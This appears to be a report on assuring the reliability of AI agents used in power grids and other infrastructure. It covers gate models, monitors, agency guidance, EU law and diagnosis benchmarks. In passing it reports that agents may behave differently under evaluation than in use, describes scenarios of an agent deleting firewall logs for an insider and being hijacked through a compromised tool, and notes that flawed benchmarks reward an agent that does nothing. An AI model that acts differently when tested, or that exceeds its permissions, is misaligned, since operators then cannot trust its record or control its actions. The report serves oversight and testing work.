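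Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on about 1% of the tests. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 of the million tests. They actually failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many, and on two of those tests eight programs failed at once.

Many of the students made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gave wrong answers in borderline cases because the computer rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points on a straight line can form an angle of 0° or 180°, depending on which point is in the middle. The shared failures involved programs from both universities, so similar teaching doesn't seem to explain them.

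Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, describe the usual explanation, which is that some inputs are harder than others for everybody. Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, and that each of two programs fails on a random 10% of the hard ones and on none of the rest. Each program fails on one input in 1,000, so independence would predict a joint failure on one input in a million. In fact both fail on 1% × 10% × 10% of inputs, or one in 10,000. In general, the chance that both fail is:

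p₁ × p₂ + Cov(θ₁, θ₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates, and θ₁ and θ₂ measure how difficult each input is for the two development teams. The covariance is positive when the teams find the same inputs difficult. Engineers usually don't know its value, so they cannot calculate the joint failure rate from p₁ and p₂ alone.

Knight and Leveson cautioned that other programs might give different results, and they did not conclude that multiple versions are useless. Burns and Littlewood, in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, note that a majority vote among three of the programs still brought a considerable improvement on average. The improvement was smaller than independence would have predicted.

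The question has become practical again because language models write programs cheaply. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), people have started experimenting with generating many versions of a program from one specification. An operator might also use a second language model as the gate for the first. But models that learned from much of the same text could easily share misconceptions, as the students did. Two models that each approve 1% of dangerous requests would both approve one in 10,000 if their errors were independent, but one in 1,000 if joint errors were ten times as common. An operator should therefore give both models the same dangerous requests and count how often both approve.

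Rojas and colleagues require a trusted solver to produce every reported number, followed by a check against physical limits. They do not consider a language model's criticism of its own or another model's answer a sufficient check.

### A simple channel that may be perfect

Littlewood avoids the problem of shared difficulty by pairing a complex system with a very simple backup. Littlewood and Rushby call the complex system channel A and the backup channel B, and either can make the whole system safe. Engineers estimate how often A fails, but for B they estimate the probability that it is imperfect, meaning it has a fault that could make it fail dangerously. The Sizewell B reactor's shutdown system prompted this work.

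Let p_A be the chance that A fails on a given demand, and p_B the chance that B is imperfect. The system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby make the pessimistic assumption that an imperfect B fails every time A does. Then:

P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = p_A × p_B

The multiplication is valid because imperfection is a permanent property of B and doesn't vary from one demand to the next. If an engineer already knows that A fails on one demand in 1,000, learning that B contains a fault somewhere doesn't make A any more likely to fail on the next demand. The failure probabilities of two fallible channels can't simply be multiplied, because a failure of one suggests that the demand is hard and that the other may fail too. The result doesn't require the two channels to fail independently, because the formula already allows for an imperfect B to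 fail every time A does.

A gate can serve as channel B. If 1% of the control-room agent's proposals are unsafe and the gate has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the average is at most one harmful action in 10,000 decisions, or about seven a year. A gate that misses 1% of unsafe proposals would give the same average, but the possibly imperfect gate has a 99% chance of letting no unsafe action through and a 1% chance of letting through as many as 730 a year.

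In practice, engineers do not know either probability exactly, and doubts about one channel may raise doubts about the other. If A fails in a way that suggests its designers misunderstood the requirements, B's designers may have misunderstood them too. Littlewood and Rushby put all such shared problems into one term, C, and assume that the system always fails when they occur:

P(system fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B

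P_A and P_B are now the engineers' best estimates, excluding the shared problems. For a well-designed system, Littlewood and Rushby suggest plausible values of one in 100,000 for C, one in 1,000 for P_A and one in 100 for P_B. These values give about one failure in 50,000 demands, and C accounts for half of that. Greatly improving both channels would at most halve the total.

For a grid agent, C could be much larger. The few lines of code that compare a simulated power flow with a limit may well be perfect, but the same can't be said of the network model and line ratings behind the simulation. Littlewood and Rushby do not apply the idea of perfection to such models of the outside world, because the models fit reality better at some times than at others. In the example where 5% of unsafe proposals rest on shared wrong data, C is one in 2,000 decisions, five times the contribution from the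 agent and gate themselves.

Burns and Littlewood extend the result to systems that run continuously. The system's failure rate is at most channel A's hourly failure rate multiplied by p_B. They recommend limiting channel B to the critical functions, and they list ways in which a supposedly perfect channel could still be wrong. The hardware might not match its manual, the analysis tool might have a bug, or an engineer might misuse the tool. The underlying theory can also be wrong. Engineers applied a 1994 proof about the timing of messages on a car's data network to at least 20 million cars before researchers found a flaw in it in 2007. The flaw would not have caused late messages in practice, but it is a reason not to set p_B to zero.

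### When blocking an action does harm

Littlewood and Rushby also examine two aircraft incidents in which monitors made matters worse or failed to help. In 1997, the pilots of an American Airlines Airbus A300 were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their main instrument displays went blank. A monitor had registered the aircraft rolling at more than 40 degrees per second and reset the equipment. It was working as specified, because its designers had considered that roll rate impossible and assumed any such reading would be faulty, but the reading was correct.

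In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped because their tanks were empty, although other tanks on board held plenty of fuel. A faulty computer was sending commands that never reached the fuel pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the warning system ignored its alarm unless both main fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the designers wanted to avoid false alarms. They recommend that monitors check conditions taken from the system's assurance case, such as whether fuel is properly distributed among the tanks.

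On a power grid, a gate with limits meant for normal operation could block an emergency disconnection that would save the rest of the network. An operator tired of such rejections might let the agent bypass the gate.

Checks also don't guarantee that the agent will find a safe action. GridDebugAgent, which Rojas and colleagues built on the older model GPT-4o, tries to repair simulated grids after faults such as the loss of a line. It changes a generator's output, disconnects some demand or operates a switch, then runs a power-flow calculation and tries again if any voltages or line loadings are still outside their limits.

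The researchers tested it on 39 cases, 13 on each of three grids. It removed every violation in 17 cases and reduced total violations from 497 to 237. A version that had to propose a single repair without simulation fixed only three cases and left 475 violations. This comparison doesn't separate the benefit of the power-flow calculations from that of having more attempts.

| Grid | Fully repaired | Violations before | Violations after |
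|---|---|---|---|
| 14 nodes | 8 of 13 | 48 | 8 |
| 30 nodes | 6 of 13 | 128 | 67 |
| 57 nodes | 3 of 13 | 321 | 162 |

The agent could not pass off a failed repair as a success, because the researchers used a power-flow calculation to count violations on the resulting network instead of relying on the agent's own account. But the calculation ran only after each change. On a real grid, the agent would have to try its repairs on a simulated copy first, with a gate controlling which repairs reached the actual switches. The average number of tool calls also rose from 13 on the smallest grid to 42.5 on the largest, so the agent is slowest where it is least likely to succeed. In the 22 cases it did not fully repair, an operator would have needed a fallback that could act before the overloaded equipment failed.

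## The view that agents should be kept to low-risk work for now

An operator can also limit the harm from an agent's mistakes by giving it only low-stakes work. In their guidance of May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access, especially to critical systems. Until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature, the agencies want organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly.

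The agencies also suggest asking whether a repetitive task needs an agent. Sometimes an organisation can stop doing the task, or there may be a less risky way to do it. In Mylonas and colleagues' search for dangerous pairs of outages, for example, a simple script found more pairs than any language model did.

### Doubts about the tests

The agencies think the methods for evaluating agents' security are immature. A small change of wording can alter a test's result, results vary from one scenario to another, and the tests capture only some of the conditions an agent will meet in use. The agencies say these problems can make it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably. They add that an agent may behave differently during an evaluation than in use, which would make a good result misleading.

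Their main concern is attackers, and they give no error rates for ordinary work. But error rates are less informative when an attacker can choose what the agent reads. An agent that mishandles one ordinary request in 10,000 might mishandle every request from an attacker who has found the right wording.

In one of the agencies' scenarios, a company lets an agent change files anywhere on its computers so that the agent can install security updates. A malicious insider asks it to install an update and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, deleting records that investigators might need. It would still pass a test of whether it installs updates correctly. Removing its permission to alter logs would prevent the harm without improving the agent itself.

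### Reversibility and containment

The agencies want organisations to put resilience, reversibility and containment of risk ahead of efficiency. An action is reversible if someone can undo it before it does lasting harm. Containment means limiting how far a mistake can spread, such as by giving each agent access to only one part of a network.

They recommend classifying an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. A person should approve any high-impact action, and the system's designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions those are. In uncertain situations, the agent should stop and pass the problem to a person.

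This leaves each organisation to judge what counts as low-risk, which can be hard in infrastructure. Deutsche Telekom's agent adjusts mobile sites during large events without waiting for approval. Each adjustment affects few sites, and engineers can presumably reverse it, but a wrong one could stop people in a packed crowd from calling an ambulance. Operators could reasonably disagree about whether this work is low-risk.

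Physical damage is also harder to undo than a software change. The agencies recommend keeping a way to roll an agent back to an earlier version that behaved well. Rolling back would prevent further mistakes, but it wouldn't repair a transformer that had already overheated. If the hypothetical control-room agent wrongly approves an outage that starts next week, an engineer has days to withdraw the approval, but if it wrongly switches off a line during a storm, the neighbouring lines could overload before anyone reacts.

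### Agents near physical equipment

Operational technology consists of the systems that monitor and control physical equipment. In CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), nine agencies from seven countries write that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in these systems, partly because such AI can invent plausible but false information.

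The agencies describe where AI typically works using the Purdue model, which divides an industrial site's computer systems into levels. Sensors and valves are at level 0, and the business network is at levels 4 and 5. Predictive machine learning typically works at levels 0 to 3, while language models typically work at levels 4 and 5, using data that may come from the control network. The agencies recommend sending such data out to the AI without giving it a lasting connection back in. An agent in that position can't send a command to a switch, though it can still write a bad recommendation.

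AI that controls equipment directly needs more caution, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. The agencies advise limiting such control unless a person is involved. They want operators to set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems when the AI performs badly. They also recommend testing the AI first on dedicated test equipment, then on more realistic equipment that is not in service, and only then in production.

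Their worked example omits false-safe errors, in which the AI declares a generator healthy that could then fail in service. In the example, an invented company wants AI to give 30 days' warning of generator failures. It will judge success by a 25% cut in downtime, a 15% cut in maintenance costs and a 10% improvement in the equipment's overall effectiveness. The only risk in the example is replacing equipment too early, which is less serious than a false-safe error. The company requires "reliable" detection but sets no limit on how many failures the AI may miss.

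### Bounded autonomy

In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) of UiT The Arctic University of Norway propose "bounded autonomy", in which an AI system's freedom to act depends on the task. They argue that neither full automation nor a simple human override is enough. Their main reason is that AI copes best with situations that resemble its training data, while infrastructure crises often involve chains of failures that nobody has seen before. They don't expect more advanced AI to remove this problem, because they think such surprises are inherent in closely connected systems.

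They distinguish four kinds of human oversight:

| Mode | What people do | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|
| Human out of the loop | Set limits and fallbacks in advance, with no routine role afterwards | Routine operation; stabilising a grid within milliseconds |
| Human on the loop | Watch the system and take over if necessary | Predictive maintenance; steady operation |
| Human in the loop | Approve each important action before it happens | Restoring service; reconfiguring a network |
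| Human in command | Set goals, safety limits and rules for escalation | Crises and disaster recovery |

An operator can combine modes or switch between them. The last mode specifies who sets the limits but not who approves each action, so an operator in a crisis would still need to choose one of the other three for each task.

Sharma and Pursiainen write mainly about robots and other AI systems with physical bodies, and base their argument on earlier research and standards rather than new experiments. They also acknowledge that people make worse decisions under stress, and that a stream of AI alerts can overload them further.

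Unlike the cyber agencies, they would let AI act alone on some dangerous work if people are physically too slow and the system has adequate safeguards. Their example of balancing a grid within milliseconds does not support using language-model agents, because the agents that Vyas and colleagues tested took two to three seconds for each decision. Cases in which an agent needs seconds and a control-room team needs many minutes are harder to judge.

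In *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) worry more about how long society will be able to change course. They argue that US infrastructure operators are adopting AI faster than anyone can put safeguards in place. They compare this to the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and exposed themselves to cyberattacks they still struggle to handle. They expect AI to replace workers gradually, which would leave fewer opportunities for people to step in. They therefore want governments and companies to make these systems more resilient now, before fixing problems or reversing course becomes too expensive.

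### What EU law requires

Both sets of agency guidance are voluntary. The European Union's AI Act is binding, but it does not restrict agents to low-risk work. Sharma and Pursiainen explain that it permits fully automated operation but requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. In infrastructure, "high-risk" covers AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity.

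Article 15 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their life. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and how the developer measured it, but Article 15 gives no minimum figure. A vendor could truthfully declare 99% accuracy for the hypothetical agent that approves every outage request, so an operator should also ask for the false-safe rate.

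Whether these duties apply depends on what counts as a safety component. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the amended definition includes a component that performs a safety function, or one whose failure endangers people's health and safety or property. An agent that disconnects lines to prevent a dangerous overload would probably qualify. An agent that advises an engineer is harder to classify, and its status may depend on how much the engineer relies on it.

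The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk duties, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, which include the infrastructure systems above, and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in products. One reason for the delay, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, was to make the necessary standards and guidelines available first. The cyber agencies also consider standards immature, but conclude that operators should restrict agents in the meantime. The postponement instead lets European infrastructure operators use high-risk agents without these duties until December 2027, although other safety laws still apply.

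*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* (2026) requires lawmakers to take the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when they write detailed aviation rules for AI safety components. It also requires the European Commission to add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the existing machinery law. Neither provision itself sets a maximum failure rate.

### What restriction costs

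Keeping agents away from dangerous work can cause harm if they would have prevented failures. Suppose that engineers working alone miss 1% of the 730 dangerous outage requests they receive each year, and so approve about seven. An agent then reads every request they have approved. It can object to requests but not approve them, and it catches half of the dangerous ones that the engineers missed. Banning this agent because it overlooks the other half would mean three or four more dangerous approvals a year.

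The benefit would disappear if the engineers became less careful because they expected the agent to catch their mistakes. If they missed 2% of the dangerous requests instead of 1%, and the agent still caught half of those, the number of dangerous approvals would return to about seven:

730 × 0.02 × 0.5 ≈ 7

Restricting agents to low-risk work also makes it hard to learn when to lift the restriction. Even if the control-room agent handled only harmless requests for a year and made no errors, that record would provide no evidence of how often it would approve a dangerous one.

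Low-risk work can still reveal that an agent is unfit for riskier work. If it confuses line numbers in monthly reports, it will probably confuse them in switching orders too. To show that an agent is fit, the operator needs to test it on dangerous requests, either in a simulator or in live operations where its answers have no effect.

### Advice that becomes a decision

An operator may believe it has restricted an agent to advice when the agent is in practice making the decisions. RC West's analysts spend around 40 hours checking about 700 requests for each day of outages, or about 3.4 minutes per request. If a manager at a similar organisation saw an agent perform well for a year and cut this to ten hours, each request would get 51 seconds. The analysts would still formally make the final decision, but they would rarely have time to find a reason to disagree.

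CISA and its partner agencies warn in their guidance that operators who rely too much on AI can miss critical safety information when the AI misses it, and may lose the skills to run equipment by hand. The agencies recommend training staff to check the AI against other evidence, such as voltage readings, vibration sensors or their own senses.

The same thing can happen between agents. In another scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only when it first deploys the agent. Other agents gradually start relying on its outputs. An attacker then takes over a minor tool that the purchasing agent uses, and can change contracts and approve payments without setting off an alarm, even though the company never decided to give the tool that much power.

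An operator could guard against this by reviewing an agent's actual influence as well as its formal permissions. The operator can easily measure how long engineers spend on each recommendation and how often they reject one. But a low rejection rate could mean either that the agent is nearly always right or that nobody is checking.

### Letting autonomy rise with evidence

The six agencies' guidance also recommends a middle course of starting with limited access, increasing an agent's independence in steps, and using continuous evaluation to decide when to expand its role or cut it back after failures. The agencies also recommend evaluating an agent at different levels of autonomy, since one that writes good recommendations may still operate switches badly. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) similarly proposes an authorization profile for each deployment, which links the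 agent's authority to evaluations of its readiness and to technical controls that enforce the limits.

The agencies do not state how much evidence an agent needs for each step, but an operator can use the zero-failure bound to estimate it. The control-room agent might begin by summarising requests that engineers also read in full. Before letting it make recommendations, the operator could require it to handle 300 dangerous test requests without missing one, which would support a miss rate of at most 1%. Before letting it approve any requests alone, the operator could require 3,000 without a miss, which would support a rate of at most 0.1%.

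Even then, the operator could limit the agent to requests for outages at least a week away, so that an engineer has time to withdraw a bad approval. If these include a tenth of the year's 730 dangerous requests, an agent that misses one in 1,000 would approve a dangerous request about once in 14 years. If the same agent handled every request, it would do so about once every 16 months. Narrowing the agent's work therefore reduces both the number of dangerous requests it receives and the harm from each mistake.

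Live operations would take decades to produce enough dangerous requests to test for a miss rate of one in 10,000, so nearly all the evidence for that step would have to come from simulation. The tests would also need to include attempts to mislead the agent, since its record on ordinary requests would not show how it responds to an attacker.

The operator should also decide in advance when to withdraw the agent's authority. One miss in 3,000 dangerous requests should be enough to return the agent to making recommendations, because the results would no longer be strong enough evidence that it meets the target of one miss in 1,000. A repaired agent, or one with a new language model, should pass a full set of new tests before it receives the old version's authority.

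Withdrawing an agent's authority is only practical if people can take over its work. The IT Nerd (2026), in *New report urges stronger OT security*, describes a survey by the SANS Institute, a cyber security training organisation, in which only 15% of respondents said that their organisations could fully sustain manual operations for more than 48 hours. Losing an agent would usually be less disruptive than losing all automation, but the operator would still need enough trained engineers to review 200 requests on the first day without it.

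## Can a test set represent real operations?

Error-free test results are evidence about an agent's future operations only if the tests resemble them. A grid operator might build tests from ten years of outage requests, alarms, switching logs and incident reports, giving the agent each past situation and checking its answer. In practice, the operator has to discard most of these records and repair the rest, which can make the tests less like the real work.

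Four projects test whether AI can find the cause of a failure, and each takes its test cases from a different source. *CloudIR-Bench* (Tran, Ha and colleagues, 2026) uses public incident reports from five cloud services. *Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses the recorded results of faults deliberately caused in a test cluster. *DISTDEBUG-BENCH* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses past bugs in distributed systems, which are programs that run across many computers. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues, 2026) uses incidents involving Volvo's driverless mining trucks.

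### From records to test cases

Serious incidents are rare, and many make poor test cases. A power grid with 20 emergencies a year would have only 200 in ten years of records. Jiang and colleagues looked for test cases in the public records of ZooKeeper, a program that coordinates groups of computers, starting with 4,789 entries. Automatic filters narrowed these to 99 bugs with a known fix and an informative report. The researchers inspected 50 and kept 18.

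Those 18 are not a random sample of ZooKeeper's failures. The researchers left out bugs fixed mainly by configuration changes or large rewrites, because they couldn't identify which lines of code were at fault. A grid operator who applied the same rule would exclude incidents with several causes that are hard to separate, which could include the worst ones.

Confidentiality keeps many more cases out of public test sets. According to Tran and colleagues, all earlier studies of incident reports used private data. Seegers and colleagues can't release their tickets, recordings, code or expert ratings, so outsiders can't check the answers or test another agent on the same incidents.

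Public reports are easier to share, but companies decide what to publish. Tran and colleagues considered nine cloud services. They rejected three because most of the reports gave too little detail about causes and repairs, and Amazon's because it had published only 17 reports. Of the 950 reports they kept, 429 came from Atlassian.

Even a detailed report contains only what engineers chose to write down. One Google report attributes a Gmail delay to a configuration change that "adversely affected how Gmail manages traffic". An agent that suspected a configuration change would almost certainly match this explanation, and evaluators couldn't use the report to check a more specific answer.

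Reports from the field can also be wrong. The truck tickets sometimes gave a time several minutes after the fault began, and some included a mistaken theory of the cause. In one case, a truck stopped at the edge of a ramp, and in some repeated runs it drove onto the edge. Briefly exceeding a speed threshold had switched off the truck's search for dangerous drops, but the reporter blamed the speed control. A single agent that read the ticket followed the reporter's theory in all three of its proposed explanations.

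If the agent will read such tickets uncorrected in service, the test should include them uncorrected. Tran and colleagues had a language model condense each report before the models under test read it, which probably made the reports clearer than those an engineer would receive during an incident.

Logs also record only what operators did, not what another action would have caused. Suppose an engineer refused an outage request and the grid stayed up. If an agent recommends approving the same request, the log doesn't show whether approval would have overloaded a line. Scoring the agent against the engineer's decision would therefore measure only whether the two agree.

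CloudIR-Bench has this problem when it tests proposed repairs, because the researchers compared each proposal with what the engineers had actually done. They judged 97 of 375 proposals correct, but some of the other 278 might also have worked. Seegers and colleagues had only a recording of each truck's run, so they could check a diagnosis but not the effect of a different manoeuvre. Studies of self-driving cars can test such changes by re-running an accident in a simulator with different software or road conditions.

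Finally, documents written after an incident often contain the answer. Tran and colleagues removed sentences that revealed the cause or the repair. Jiang and colleagues deleted later comments and all code changes made after the date of the test case. An automatic check flagged 102 of 360 attempts by GPT-5.4 for possible leaks before they removed those code changes, and four afterwards.

A model may also remember a public incident from its training. To test for this, Jiang and colleagues gave a model 66 bug reports but no access to the code. It named 21% of the faulty functions, and telling it each bug's official number didn't help. With access to the code, it found 47%. This suggests memory was not the main reason for its success, though the researchers can't rule it out.

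Seegers and colleagues dealt with leaks by giving the agents each truck's code as it stood just before the fix, with only part of its earlier history. A grid operator would need to do the same with its network model, line ratings, weather forecasts and outage schedule. An operator whose databases keep only the latest values can't reconstruct what an engineer knew at the time.

### What the four benchmarks found

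The table summarises the cases, how the researchers established the right answers and how well the agents did. Kappa and alpha measure agreement between people who label or rate the same cases. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

| Study | Cases | Source of the right answers | Agreement | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tran and colleagues | 950 public incident reports | Two researchers labelled each report | Kappa 0.89–0.91 for three services, 0.63–0.64 for two | 26% of 375 sampled diagnoses correct |
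| Wang and colleagues | 754 deliberately caused faults | The fault itself; two auditors and an adjudicator checked the labels | Reviewers revised 9.4% of the labels | Best accuracy 78% on one system, 68% on the other |
| Jiang and colleagues | 120 real bugs from 11 systems | Three people labelled each bug, using its fix | Alpha 0.92 for files, 0.87 for functions (51 bugs) | Best model found 73% of the faulty code |
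| Seegers and colleagues | 12 truck incidents | The fix; two engineers rated the explanations | Alpha 0.33 | Faulty file found in 10 cases; engineers accepted an explanation in 9 and 4 |

Agreement between labellers doesn't guarantee that a label is right. Tran and colleagues' two labellers had not worked on the incidents, so they could both misread a report in the same way. GitHub and Atlassian, the two services with lower agreement, supplied 60% of the reports.

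The low accuracy on CloudIR-Bench could mean that the models reason badly or that the reports leave out necessary facts. The sampled diagnoses came from three models well behind the current ones, and the three received only a title and a summary, without logs or diagnostic tools. An experienced engineer might not have found the cause from that either, but the researchers did not test one.

Automatic marking makes the problem worse. A configuration change in the system that distributes traffic stopped Google customers from attaching files to support requests. A model wrongly blamed a vague problem with the "backend service, API, or database", but it still scored well on textual similarity because its answer shared words such as "file upload" with the official one. The 26% comes from human marking, which is more reliable but much slower.

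Wang and colleagues avoided these problems by causing the faults themselves, so they knew the cause of each one. If agents had investigated the live cluster, two agents could have faced different versions of the same fault, because a fault can be more severe, last longer or spread further in one run than in another, depending on what else the computers are doing. A difference in their scores might then have had nothing to do with the agents.

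The researchers therefore saved a snapshot of each fault by running 12 diagnostic tools on the faulty cluster in advance and storing the results. They stored an average of 599 results per case for the smaller system and 1,708 for the larger one. An agent can choose which tools to use and in what order, and every agent that makes the same query gets the same result. However, it can't restart a program and see whether the problem goes away, so the benchmark tests only diagnosis.

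Causing faults deliberately also introduces a selection effect. The researchers discarded 46 of 800 planned faults because they didn't produce stable or diagnosable symptoms. That was sensible for a benchmark, but faults that come and go are some of the hardest to deal with in real operations.

The snapshots let the researchers check whether an agent had gathered enough evidence for its answer. GPT-5 named the right cause without complete evidence in 33% of cases on the smaller system and 29% on the larger one. Human reviewers examined 100 such investigations by three models and confirmed gaps in 95. Most often, the agent had found a telling error message and stopped without checking the setting that caused it.

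*DataTrace* (Kwok, Lin and Luo, 2027) found a similar problem using faults planted in databases. On average, 18% of a model's correct answers came from investigations that covered less than half of the expected evidence. These answers should worry an operator, because an agent that guesses from a familiar symptom will be wrong when a different fault produces the same symptom.

On Jiang and colleagues' real bugs, results depended heavily on what the bug report contained. Among reports with no usable record of where the program had crashed, GPT-6 Astra found 95% of the faulty code when the report named a faulty function and 66% when it named none of the faulty code. Its overall score of 73% therefore depends on how many reports of each kind the test set includes.

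The truck study is closest to safety-critical operations, but it has only 12 cases, which the researchers chose for variety. Several agents working together found the faulty file in ten cases, compared with eight for a single agent, but cost $8.69 per incident instead of $0.94. A difference of two cases is too small to show that the extra agents helped.

The disagreement between the two engineers is more informative. Both worked on the trucks' driving software, and both could see the actual fix. One accepted at least one of the top three explanations in nine cases, the other in only four. A study with one expert would have reported an acceptance rate of 75% or 33%, depending on the engineer.

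### Operational profiles and re-weighting

None of the four benchmarks contains failures in the proportions in which they occur. To predict how often an agent will fail in service, an operator also needs an operational profile. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) defines one by dividing an agent's work into groups of similar difficulty and giving each group the probability that the next demand will belong to it. If p is a group's share of operations and f is the agent's failure rate on that group, then:

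overall failure rate = p₁ × f₁ + p₂ × f₂ + … + p_K × f_K

Suppose faults make up 1% of a control room's work but half of the test set, and the agent fails on 0.1% of routine cases and 10% of faults.

| Kind of case | Agent's failure rate | Share of test set | Adds to test result | Share of operations | Adds to failures in operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 0.1% | 50% | 0.05% | 99% | 0.099% |
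| Fault | 10% | 50% | 5.00% | 1% | 0.100% |
| Total | | 100% | 5.05% | 100% | 0.199% |

The agent's failure rate is 5.05% on the test but would be about 0.2% in operation, so the test result is a misleading forecast. The lower rate could still be misleading as a measure of safety, because half of the failures in operation would happen during faults, when a wrong answer is most likely to do harm. At 200 decisions a day, the agent would make about 145 errors a year, 73 of them during faults. An operator should look at both failure rates in the table before combining them.

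It still makes sense to fill half of the test set with faults. A random sample of 1,000 cases would contain only about ten faults, and an agent that fails on 10% of faults would have a 35% chance of handling all ten correctly. With 500 faults, the same agent would fail about 50 times, which is enough to measure its failure rate reasonably well. The test set doesn't need to match the mix of cases in real operations, as long as the operator knows that mix and re-weights the results to reflect it.

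Without those proportions, two careful testers can reach different results. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives the example of a program that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 pictures of cats and 100 of dogs measures 94% accuracy, and one who reverses the numbers measures 86%. In Germany, which has about four cats for every three dogs, the true accuracy would be 90.7%.

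The effect can be much larger for agents. On the larger of Wang and colleagues' two systems, GPT-5 correctly diagnosed nearly 90% of the easy and medium faults but almost none of the hard ones. Its overall accuracy was 68% because hard faults made up about a quarter of the cases. Its accuracy would be about 84% if hard faults made up 5% of an operator's incidents, and about 44% if they made up half.

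Estimating the proportion of each type of task in real use is difficult. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) notes that records of use are incomplete, with few examples of some important tasks, and that a public dataset is only a stand-in for real use. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) offers a method for combining test results across tasks, but it assumes that the user already knows these proportions, called the operational profile. Its experiments used the sizes of public benchmarks instead, and it leaves deriving a profile from real use to future research.

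A short log may contain no examples of a rare but important situation. To account for this, *More Agents, More Reliable?* uses the imprecise Dirichlet model, which estimates each group's share of demands as a range instead of a single figure. If m of the M demands in a log belong to a group, the range runs from m/(M + s) to (m + s)/(M + s), where s controls how cautious the estimate is. A common choice is s = 2.

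For example, a week's log of 1,400 outage requests might contain none from an ice storm. With s = 2, ice-storm requests could still make up between zero and 2/1,402, or 0.14%, of operations. If the agent fails on half of them, they could cause as many as seven failures in 10,000 decisions. The operator therefore couldn't use that log to claim an overall failure rate of one in 10,000, even if the agent never failed on anything else. A log that covers several winters would help much more than a larger log from one quiet summer.

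The number of situations grows quickly when several conditions vary at once. Wiesbrock gives the example of automatic train operation, where the weather, curves in the track, signals and nearby traffic can all affect whether a system detects an obstacle. Ten conditions with five possible values each would give almost ten million combinations, and no railway could count how often each one occurs. Wiesbrock's method needs only the frequency of each value on its own and information on how the conditions influence one another, such as how temperature depends on the season. Algorithms then estimate how often each combination occurs.

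This is practical, but the accuracy of the estimate depends on which dependencies experts remember to include. Suppose a grid has several lines out of service 1% of the time and loses important sensor readings 1% of the time. The two coincide 0.01% of the time if they are unrelated, but could coincide up to 1% of the time, a hundred times as often, if ice storms cause both.

Re-weighting also can't correct for differences within a group. If the test faults are mostly clean failures of one line and the real ones are mostly messy, the measured 10% failure rate will be too low even if the operator knows the exact share of faults. Wiesbrock recommends dividing groups further until the system is about equally likely to fail on any case within one, but admits that this is hardly possible to do systematically. Operators should at least separate the cases their engineers find difficult from the rest.

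### Wrong answers in the key

Errors in the answer key limit how low a failure rate a test can measure. τ-bench marks an agent by comparing the airline's database at the end of a task with a target version. Rabanser and colleagues value this method because its result is unambiguous, but the result can still be wrong. They also reported that an earlier check had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks. If the test rejected correct work on all 24, a perfect agent would score 52%, and an agent could score higher only by making the same mistakes as the key.

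Removing the faulty tasks solves that problem but leaves only 26. By the zero-failure bound, an agent that completed all of them once could still have a failure rate of up to 11%.

Even a small share of wrong answer keys can spoil a test of a nearly perfect agent. An operator who wants to show a failure rate of one in 10,000 might run 30,000 tests. If 1% of the answer keys wrongly reject correct answers, a perfect agent will appear to fail 300 times. An agent that really fails once in 10,000 will appear to fail about 303 times, and that difference is too small to tell the two agents apart.

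The operator could find the three real failures by having engineers review all 303. Such reviews often find scoring mistakes. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) examined 150 failures recorded in tests of agents that operate websites and other software. The agent's work was acceptable in 16 cases and the task was broken in another seven, so 15% of the recorded failures were wrong. One benchmark had no wrong verdicts among 24 failures. It used a program to check the records the agent had changed, instead of comparing the wording of answers.

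Answer keys that accept wrong answers are harder to find, because the mistakes are hidden among thousands of passes. *Veritas* (2026) examined τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, and found 24 airline tasks (not the 24 faulty ones in the original benchmark) for which the reference solution changes nothing in the database. An agent that does nothing gets full marks on 23 of them. A test of outage requests could have the same weakness if the right answer were usually to leave the network unchanged.

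Simple checks can catch some of these mistakes. An operator can run an agent that does nothing, one that approves every request and one that refuses every request. If any of them passes a case that should require careful work, the answer key needs checking. Human review is still necessary. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) reports that a review of its 580 prepared tasks found 101 that needed correction.

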